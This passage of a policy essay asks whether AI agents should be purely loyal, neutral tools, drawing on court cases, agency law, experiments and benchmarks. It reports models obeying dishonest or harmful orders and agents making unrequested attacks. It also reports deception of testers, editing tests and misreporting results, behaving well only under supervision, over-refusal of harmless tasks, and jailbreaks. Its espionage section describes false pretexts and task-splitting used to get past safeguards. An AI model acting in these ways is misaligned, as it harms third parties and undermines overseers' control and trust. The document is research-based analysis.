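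Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued an order barring the agent from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge thought a user's permission may not be enough when the website prohibits the agent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect.

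At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers itself. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4 the court ruled that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It called the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling depended largely on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence the judges had, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon (Mondaq, *Ninth Circuit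 Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, by which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals.

Several civil liberties groups had wanted this outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

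The ruling is the best authority for defenders of neutral agents, but it covers little more than the meaning of one verb. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for wrongfully caused harm). The facts were also easy in one respect, because a Comet user who asks for batteries wants the agent to enter Amazon's shop and buy them, whereas Walter never asked for an invented trial. The judges also noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

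Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, thinks the opinion encourages courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. A provider that does too much will cross what he calls an undefined and invisible line and become the legally relevant actor. He also asks what the ruling means for users. If the assistant's access to Amazon counts as the user's own, Amazon may be able to sue the user, and the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

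#### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

Amazon then returned to the trial court with an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, the factual basis of the August ruling may not hold. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger,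 2026). On December 1, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Amazon has started using contracts instead of the hacking law. On September 20 it blocked Muse, Meta's new shopping agent, and told customers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. One of its complaints was that Muse doesn't identify itself. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Meta had already told users the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". If the agent simply is the user, it has nothing to disclose, but a shop may reasonably want to know whether it is dealing with a person or a program, and the law attaches consequences when human agents hide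 whom they are acting for.

### What the law asks of human agents

Suppose Walter hires a saleswoman, Ines, and tells her to "sell this". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, sets out her duties to him and to everyone else.

She must act loyally for Walter's benefit in everything connected with the job and follow his lawful instructions. If she wrongs a customer, she is personally liable, and it is no defence that Walter told her to. Walter is usually liable as well, because an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

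If Ines knows that the tonic is sugar water and tells customers it relieves arthritis, they can sue both her and Walter. If Walter has deceived her too and she repeats his claims in good faith, she generally isn't liable for fraud. The law doesn't require her to investigate her employer. But it gives her a personal reason to refuse once she knows the claim is false, and Walter has to find somebody willing to risk being sued.

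A purely loyal assistant would be more obedient than the law allows any human agent to be. Someone defending such an assistant can avoid this comparison, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. But the defender can then no longer argue that the assistant's loyalty is morally admirable, because people don't admire instruments for being loyal.

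Employers also control human agents through pay, supervision, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. *Governing AI Agents*, by the law professor Noam Kolt, argues that these methods probably won't work well on software. An AI agent can't fear losing its job, its decisions are hard to interpret, and it may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to watch. The paper calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents visible to outsiders and settle who pays when they do harm.

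### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the limit that the law puts on Ines into the software. A law-following AI is loyal but refuses to break certain laws for its principal. An AI henchman has no such limit. It avoids only the crimes that would bring its principal more trouble than profit, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

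1. AI agents will be able to do most of what people do at a computer, including things that would be illegal if a person did them.
2. Loyal agents will not obey the law by default, and some customers will want henchmen.
3. Punishing people afterwards will not deter enough of the harm, especially when the principal is a government.
4. AI systems can read laws written in ordinary language and reason about them.
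5. Democratically made law is a more legitimate limit on an agent than the moral views of the company that built it.
6. So, at least where the stakes are high, the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require companies to design them to comply.

The claim about punishment is strongest for governments. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon people who break federal law for him. Human officials still fear prison and disgrace, and some have consciences, so a leader who wants something illegal done has to find people willing to do it. AI agents that carry out illegal orders would remove that obstacle.

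The claim is weaker for private users like Walter. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars at a Cambridge conference in August 2025 thought liability rules borrowed from employment or corporate law could give private companies good enough incentives. Others pointed out that insurers will often pay the damages, in which case liability improves behaviour only if insurers can price the risk or make their customers reduce it. Insurance doesn't seem to have improved computer security much. The report adds that liability seems unfair as well as weak when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent order, which would be Walter's situation if he was honest.

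The claim about *reading the law* already looks plausible. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, which is easier for speed limits than for negligence. The workshop report notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. One study found that language models judge carelessness much as jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs. But an agent in the middle of a job has to find out the facts that an exam would supply.

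The claim about *legitimacy* addresses a common complaint about assistants that refuse requests. A user who resents a company's opinions about what is harmful has less reason to resent a statute, because her own representatives could repeal it. Law is also more precise than morality, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

But a law has different effects when agents obey it automatically. People object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to apply them rarely. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent follows a statute's words or its purpose. An agent trying to prevent crime might even learn to refuse men requests that it grants to women, because men commit more violent crime, and so break discrimination law.

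O'Keefe and his co-authors accept some of this. They would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and might let an agent take some legal risks. They aren't sure when the requirement makes sense outside government. A defender of neutrality can fairly say their article gives only limited support for a rule about ordinary people's shopping assistants.

Katalina Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) criticizes the proposal on technical grounds. She agrees that something can have legal duties without being a full legal person, since the law already contains examples, but she doubts that companies can make obedience last. In recent experiments, capable models deceived or blackmailed people to reach their goals, sometimes despite explicit prohibitions. She therefore warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during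 testing and breaks it when supervision weakens. A company could then use its agent's good test results as a legal defence without having made the agent any safer. She recommends tests designed to catch this behaviour, and monitoring after release.

This is a serious objection to relying on law-following design alone, but it doesn't support pure loyalty, because if training can't reliably make an agent obey the law, it probably can't reliably make it obey Walter either.

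The computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai, who wrote *AI Agents and the Law*, also want agents to be loyal only within the law. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) they put more trust in ordinary software engineering. An agent has to work through other companies' systems to book a flight or publish an advertisement, and those systems can limit what it does. They think people remain responsible for what agents do and see no need to treat agents as legal persons. This suits a defender of neutrality better than O'Keefe's proposal does, though it shifts much of the policing to the airline and the advertising platform.

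The choice between these designs makes little practical difference to Walter. A law-following agent could still sell his sugar water as a soft drink, write cheerful ads for it and haggle over the price. It would refuse to invent the trial, whether Walter was a swindler or merely gullible.

### Can a model see what a request is for?

Walter's ad-writing tool had no way to detect that the tonic was worthless, since an honest herbalist could have typed the same request. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a general objection on this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software). The text may be identical, and the harm lies in the link or attachment that the sender adds later. They conclude that safeguards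 inside the model will do little in such cases, and that defences belong in places such as email filters and browsers.

The argument is considerably stronger than Sacks's claim about developers' ignorance, because even a provider that has read every word of a request may not know its purpose. Since harm is rare, any filter that guessed purposes from short requests would mistake some nurses and novelists for people who intend harm.

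Sometimes, however, the user's purpose doesn't matter. A tool that adds "clinically proven" to an ad without having seen a trial makes a claim it has no basis for, whoever is asking. Leaving those words out doesn't require suspecting Walter of anything. In other cases the model doesn't have to guess the purpose because the user states it, as when a man says he wants to frighten his former wife.

An agent also sees more than a chatbot does. To sell the tonic, it may read the supplier's invoice for sugar and food colouring, the customers' complaints, and an email in which Walter jokes about the fools who buy it. The access that makes an agent useful gives it much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor's email writer lacks. Walter could still hide his purpose by using separate agents to buy ingredients, write copy and handle complaints. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences elsewhere would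 then be strong again, but it supports adding defences and doesn't require an agent that has read the invoice to keep helping.

### The lawyer's excuse

Lawyers plan and act for their clients, and people don't usually hold them responsible for what the clients want. This is the best comparison for a defender of purely loyal agents, because lawyers act knowingly. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly all states have adopted in some form, provide that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities.

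In a well-known 1986 defence of this arrangement, the law professor Stephen Pepper argued that people need lawyers to use the law. If lawyers helped only with aims they approved of, they would be imposing their own morals on their clients, and people without a sympathetic lawyer would have fewer rights in practice. The same could be true of AI assistants if people come to need them for ordinary business. This is a good argument against an assistant that refuses lawful requests because its maker finds them distasteful.

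But the excuse, unlike pure loyalty, has a limit. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may not help a client with conduct that she knows is criminal or fraudulent. She can tell Walter which health claims are illegal and what the penalties are, and she can defend him after his arrest. She can't write the advertisement with the invented trial or knowingly lie to his customers for him. If he keeps using her services for the fraud, she has to stop representing him.

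A lawyer also can't protect herself by not asking. The same association warned lawyers in a 2020 ethics opinion not to ignore facts that suggest a high probability of crime or fraud, and since 2023 its Model Rules have required them to look into the circumstances before taking on a client and while representing one. So a lawyer who suspects a bad purpose has to find out more, whereas under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, a model could keep writing.

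The excuse also depends on where the lawyer is working. In court, Walter's lawyer can present his side as favourably as the rules permit because another lawyer will attack it and a judge or jury will decide. Her one-sidedness is part of a procedure that is supposed to reach a fair result. Murray Schwartz, another law professor, argued in 1978 that a lawyer who negotiates a deal or advises in private, with no opponent and no impartial judge, can't claim the same freedom from moral responsibility.

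Walter's agent nearly always works in private. The woman who asks it about her prescription drugs has no lawyer, and no judge is reading the conversation. She might one day have her own assistant that looks for the trial and finds nothing, which would give Walter's agent something like an opponent. Until such assistants are common, most customers will have nobody to challenge an agent that argues only for the seller.

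## What happens when people delegate to a compliant machine

If an AI agent is only a tool, using one shouldn't change a person's moral choices. Someone who wouldn't lie in a handwritten letter doesn't start lying because he buys a word processor, and if he does lie, he is to blame. Experiments can test whether people's behavior also stays the same when they use an AI agent.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The researchers suspected that people would ask a machine to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves, and that the machine would carry out orders a human assistant would refuse.

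### Cheating at dice

In the first experiments, each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and had to report them, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used tasks like this in hundreds of studies, and the results predict dishonesty elsewhere, such as fare-dodging.

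Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the numbers themselves | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Tell the program, for example, to report a 1 as a 6 | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | Pick the data of a player who had cheated | About 50% |
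| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | Turn it away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program. The results were much the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

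The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had a one in seven chance of being counted as honest. But random choice doesn't explain why at least a third of the people who cheated turned the dial all the way to "maximize profit". The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

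The fall from 95% to 75% is smaller, but it counts more directly against the prediction. The researchers hadn't expected it, because a person who writes a rule states the lie as plainly as one who types a false number. The program only followed its rules, as a perfectly neutral tool would, yet people using it cheated more.

A defender of neutrality can answer that these people were still responsible for their choices, which seems right. The rule-writers had written out the lie, and in a separate check, people generally understood how a program trained on each set of data would behave. So the prediction is half wrong, since using the tool changed what people chose but didn't remove their responsibility.

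People usually instruct an AI assistant in words, not with a dial. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. They said they had meant about 25% of the instructions as requests to cheat, close to the result for written rules. Scientific American quotes a participant in a related tax experiment who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, in the dice task, told the agent to do what it thought right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

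There was no clear evidence that participants asked the chatbot to cheat at dice more than they asked the human. In the tax experiment the difference was small. On average, participants wanted the human to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine to declare 82.9%. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that handing decisions to a machine made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

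### Who refuses

The larger difference was in whether agents followed the instructions. When participants asked them to cheat as much as possible at dice, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The human agents who refused did so even though they could have earned a small bonus by complying.

About 15% of the instructions in the dice task were to cheat fully. If 1,000 people gave instructions at that rate, human agents would carry out about 63 of the 150 dishonest orders, and GPT-4 about 140. The people giving orders are equally dishonest in both cases, but many orders fail with human agents because a second person has to agree to them.

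In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Humans carried out 26% of the orders to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models were more cautious here because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing.

In another of their experiments, participants could choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If real customers behave the same way, leaving misuse to the market will reward the provider whose assistant cheats for them, at least until the victims can hold someone liable.

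The researchers also tested three warnings. The first was a general reminder about honesty and fairness, the second said that misreporting the die was dishonest, and the third told the model it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) or at the end of the participant's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in every version. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually kept cheating unless the third warning came at the end of the participant's message.

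A dishonest user won't add that ban himself. The provider could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but would have to anticipate each kind of cheating and ban it separately.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules? (2026)* reports somewhat better results for prohibitions. Most of the twelve models tested always obeyed a strictly worded rule when they had no incentive to break it. When the researchers also told them the penalty for breaking it, the models obeyed much less often, perhaps because they treated the penalty as a price. They mentioned the rule in their reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they rarely broke it out of ignorance. An agent that knows the rule and weighs the fine against the profit is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues call a henchman.

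### Small stakes and old models

Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the dice. People might cheat less when a lie could end their career, or more when it could earn them a fortune, and we can't tell which from an experiment with stakes this small. The participants were Americans recruited online. In the tax experiment, the researchers excluded 298 of the 993 people who gave instructions, because they seemed to be bots or had written instructions that made no sense.

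The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with current models, but researchers have tested newer ones on other tasks.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in a scenario where a company's chief executive orders them to hide evidence of fraud and violence. Google's Gemini 2.5 obeyed in eight of ten runs, Gemini 3 Pro in nine, and GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in all ten. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused. The exact rates don't mean much because they come from a single scenario, but the difference between models that always obeyed and models that never did is hard to attribute to chance.

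*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers? (2026)* measured how often agents cheated when working in teams, which is different from obeying an order to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, although it comes from the same company as the two models that refused the chief executive. So obedience to dishonest orders is not a fixed property of machines, and one company's models can behave well in one test and badly in another. A provider that sells a purely loyal assistant has chosen to keep a kind of compliance that other developers have at least partly removed.

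### Agents with plainly harmful jobs

AgentHarm, a set of tests that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, covers more serious wrongs than lying about dice. It has 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and each requires an agent to use two to eight simulated tools in a sensible order. GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without any attempt to trick it, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents (2026)*. When the testers added a jailbreak, a standard text designed to get around refusals, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%.

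The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, published in November 2026 by the developer of the Beam model, gives newer measurements from two tests of six models. The first test placed the agent in the middle of a prepared task, at a point where the next step was harmful. The models took that step at most 7.3% of the time, and three of them never did. In the second test, another AI model led the agent through a scenario that developed as they went along. Harmful compliance then ranged from 14.5% for Beam to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.6, which never took the harmful step in the first test, complied 23.3% of the time in the second.

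All six models, including the one made by the company that ran the comparison, did worse in the second test. The company has an obvious interest in how its model ranks against its rivals', but this result doesn't depend on the ranking. An agent may refuse a harmful step that comes up suddenly but take the same step at the end of a longer exchange.

*AgentHazard (2026)* focuses on tasks whose steps each look reasonable but cause harm when combined. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 73.63% of the harmful tasks. This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether a model can recognise a bad purpose, though it doesn't show that models always fail to.

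Some agents are much more cautious. *SEAM (2026)* tested agents on computer tasks where the route to completion included a harmful action. Five setups that used proprietary models took that action in at most 3.6% of runs, while the other agents took it in 17.5–91.6%. Every agent also received a harmless version of each task. Three of the five cautious setups finished only 24.2–65.5% of these, while most of the less cautious agents finished over 90%. One agent had a low harm rate mostly because it ran out of steps before it could do anything. These results support users who complain that safeguards get in the way of honest work, and they show that a provider can't take a low harm rate as proof of good judgement.

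### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

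Anthropic made that estimate itself, based on the speed and volume of the requests and the pattern of activity. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the claim. The figure also depends on what counts as a unit of work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a human did a small share of the labour but made the decision to attack. Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and preparing the attack, and the human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

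Humans also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. They had to check Claude's results, because these sometimes included made-up findings or passwords that didn't work. So it makes moral sense to blame the users. But blaming them does little to help the victims, because neutrality relied on enforcers who could reach the wrongdoer, and hackers who work for a foreign government have little to fear from them.

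Claude's training to avoid harm did not stop the attack. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked innocent. They would not have needed to do either with a purely loyal assistant. Anthropic found them because the activity went on long enough to trigger its monitoring, and it then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected. A provider that never looked at how customers used its model would not have had the chance to do this.

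### Harm that nobody asked for

Claude did what the hackers wanted, but an agent can also attack someone when its user doesn't want it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, made unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI, however, maintains that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

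In this case, the user gave the agent a permitted task and the agent chose the attack, so the user can't be blamed for misusing the agent. The same is true when Walter is honest and his agent invents a clinical trial. In both cases, prosecutors have nobody to charge unless they turn to the provider.

AISI, a government body that specialises in AI safety, was the user in one such case. On 28 July 2026 it discovered that agents in its own cyber tests had gone beyond the limits it had set. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that some of the actions affected real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as saying that the agent "was never instructed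 to deceive". AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI was partly at fault, because it had made the tests very hard and errors in some of them led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs the agent tried to deceive people even though it had everything it needed to do the task properly.

A defender of neutrality could compare the user to a dog owner who doesn't want his dog to bite anyone, but is responsible if he knows that it bites and lets it out anyway. The comparison fits a company that has tested an agent and deploys it despite bad results. It fits less well for someone who bought a subscription last week, because only the provider has run the tests.

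She may not find out afterwards either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control (2026)* describes coding tasks that an agent could complete only by cheating, for instance by editing the test meant to check its work. Three models cheated in a total of 264 runs and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72, so a user who relied on the agent's account would have had no clear warning in the other 192.

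Unrequested harm is much rarer in ordinary office work, and it has been declining. *WorkBench Revisited (2026)* reports that GPT-4 accidentally did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks in 2024, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.9% in 2026. At the newer rate, a million such tasks would still produce 19,000 accidents, though many would be trivial. The coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench (2026)* completed more than 95% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm the testers were looking for. The testers had deliberately looked for tasks that lead agents to cause harm, so this figure doesn't represent ordinary programming.

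Better models may therefore make accidents rare enough for product liability and insurance to handle. Attacks like Astra's are harder to prevent by improving the models. The product OpenAI sells has safeguards designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% rate doesn't apply to it. But a provider that refused to police its users would have to give up many of those safeguards, because a filter that stops an agent from breaking into a stranger's computer also stops the user who asked it to.

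## What a duty to serve everyone would mean for AI providers

Telephone companies had a duty to serve everyone, and they were not blamed for what callers did. An AI provider that claims the same freedom from blame should expect legislators to ask whether it should also have to serve everyone. Several writers have proposed such a duty for AI, mostly to protect small companies that build products on a large provider's model. Their proposals would do little for a user whose assistant has refused a request.

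### Anthropic and Windsurf

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A start-up might build a research tool for lawyers on one of OpenAI's foundation models and pay OpenAI for each question the tool sends. But OpenAI also sells its own applications and invests in other companies that do, such as Harvey, which makes a legal tool, so it has a reason to favour some customers over others. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out that no law stops it from favouring Harvey. *AI Neutrality*, their report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, proposes a rule against such favouritism.

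Their main example is Windsurf, which sold an AI coding tool that used a version of Claude by default. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic had a competing coding tool, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase; Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the company.

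Kaplan's reason is easy to understand, since few businesses want to supply their main rival, but it had nothing to do with how Windsurf's users used Claude. According to press reports, Anthropic also acted in January 2026 to stop a customer's customer, xAI, from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool.

### The proposed rule

Ramzanali and Rajan's model legislation would prohibit "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions of a model. They adapted this clause from the Communications Act of 1934. They would also prohibit providers from:

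- bundling a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power is scarce;
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. The draft imposes only half of a carrier's duty, because it has no counterpart to a telephone company's duty to provide service on reasonable request. A provider could decline to sell a model to anybody, as long as it didn't discriminate unfairly.

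The draft also lists grounds for refusal. A provider would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on government sanctions and national security lists. It would not have to obstruct compliance with a law or a court order. The last ground is badly drafted. Read literally, it means that the law doesn't require a provider to *protect against* "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which would suit the maker of a purely loyal assistant. But the report proposes exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, so the clause is evidently meant to let providers refuse service on those grounds. A legislature would need to rewrite it.

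These exceptions don't cover harmful but lawful uses. A provider usually doesn't need an exception to refuse such a use, because refusing it to everyone doesn't discriminate between similar customers.

| What the provider does | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Cuts off a coding tool because a rival may buy it | Unlawful, unless the sale makes the tool a different kind of customer |
| Gives its own coding tool faster responses than competing tools | Unlawful without a good reason |
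| Refuses to write phishing emails for anyone | Lawful |
| Refuses to serve any betting app | Probably lawful |
| Refuses every betting app except one it has invested in | Unlawful |

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have protected Windsurf. Anthropic would presumably reply that a tool owned by OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to an independent one, a phrase the draft doesn't define. That argument would have been weak in June 2025, when OpenAI didn't yet own Windsurf, but a sale would have strengthened it.

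Under this kind of neutrality, a provider can keep its rule against betting, but it has to apply the rule to every betting app, including those of its friends. It can still refuse a user who simply wants help with a bet.

### Other versions of the idea

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules. In a Brookings Institution article, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make a shorter case for the same kind of rule. They want to bar providers from cutting off a customer because it competes with them, and from slowing down competitors while speeding up their own applications. They note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits certain large platforms from favouring their own services, although the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

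The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made a broader argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Ramzanali and Rajan cite. They expect concentration among model providers to lead to high prices, poor service, discrimination and less innovation by the companies that depend on those providers. Narechania had argued earlier that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market where one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little, which favours companies that are already large. Legislators regulated railways and telephone networks partly because they had similar costs.

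The Vanderbilt draft would apply to any provider, however small, that offers a foundation model across state lines. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) would impose the duty on a provider only if its customers can't switch to another model without expensive rebuilding or worse results, it competes with those customers, and it can make their service worse without changing the advertised price, for example through slower responses or missing features.

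Their "Neutral Inference" rule would impose three obligations on such a provider. First, it would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. Auditors could test this by comparing the provider's own product with similar outside ones over a week. They would investigate any lasting gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times or the rate of denials, unless the provider had documented an objective reason for it. Second, the provider would have to record how its model chooses between other companies' tools and services, so that auditors could check, for example, whether an agent booking hotels always chose the provider's business partner. Third, it would have to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

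Besanson and Celani also observe that a provider can plausibly blame poor service on safety or abuse prevention. Suppose a provider classifies a rival's coding tool as a security risk and puts that tool's requests through slow extra checks, but exempts its own tool, which can do exactly the same things. Under a neutrality rule, auditors could expose this just by finding out whether the provider applies the checks to its own tool, without deciding whether the checks are a good idea. The rule would therefore regulate policing to some extent but still allow it.

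### Three objections

#### Competition may be enough

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI received about half of companies' spending on access to models at the end of 2023. By 2025 OpenAI's share had fallen to 27%, while Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. Such rapid change doesn't suggest a lasting monopoly. Windsurf itself came to offer more than 20 models, including several that developers can download.

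Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another dominates for a few months after releasing the best model. A start-up that loses access to the best model for those months might not survive until another provider releases a better one. This is a fair point about coding tools, whose users notice small differences and can leave easily, but it is less convincing for the many applications that would work nearly as well with the second-best model.

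#### Antitrust law rarely forces anyone to deal

American companies, even very large ones, are generally free to choose their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon, alleging that it had deliberately delayed orders from rivals that needed its network. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that failing to do so did not violate antitrust law. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building networks and that judges would end up setting prices and terms.

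The Supreme Court left room for an exception when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement it had entered voluntarily, and Windsurf could have argued that Anthropic had willingly sold to it before. But Windsurf would also have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which would have been difficult because Anthropic had 40% of the market.

*Trinko* makes a lawsuit against a model provider hard to win, but Congress could still pass a law. Congress created Verizon's duty to share, and regulators were enforcing it. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer legislation for similar reasons, although they also mention antitrust suits, Federal Trade Commission rules and voluntary agreements.

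#### The provider's own speech

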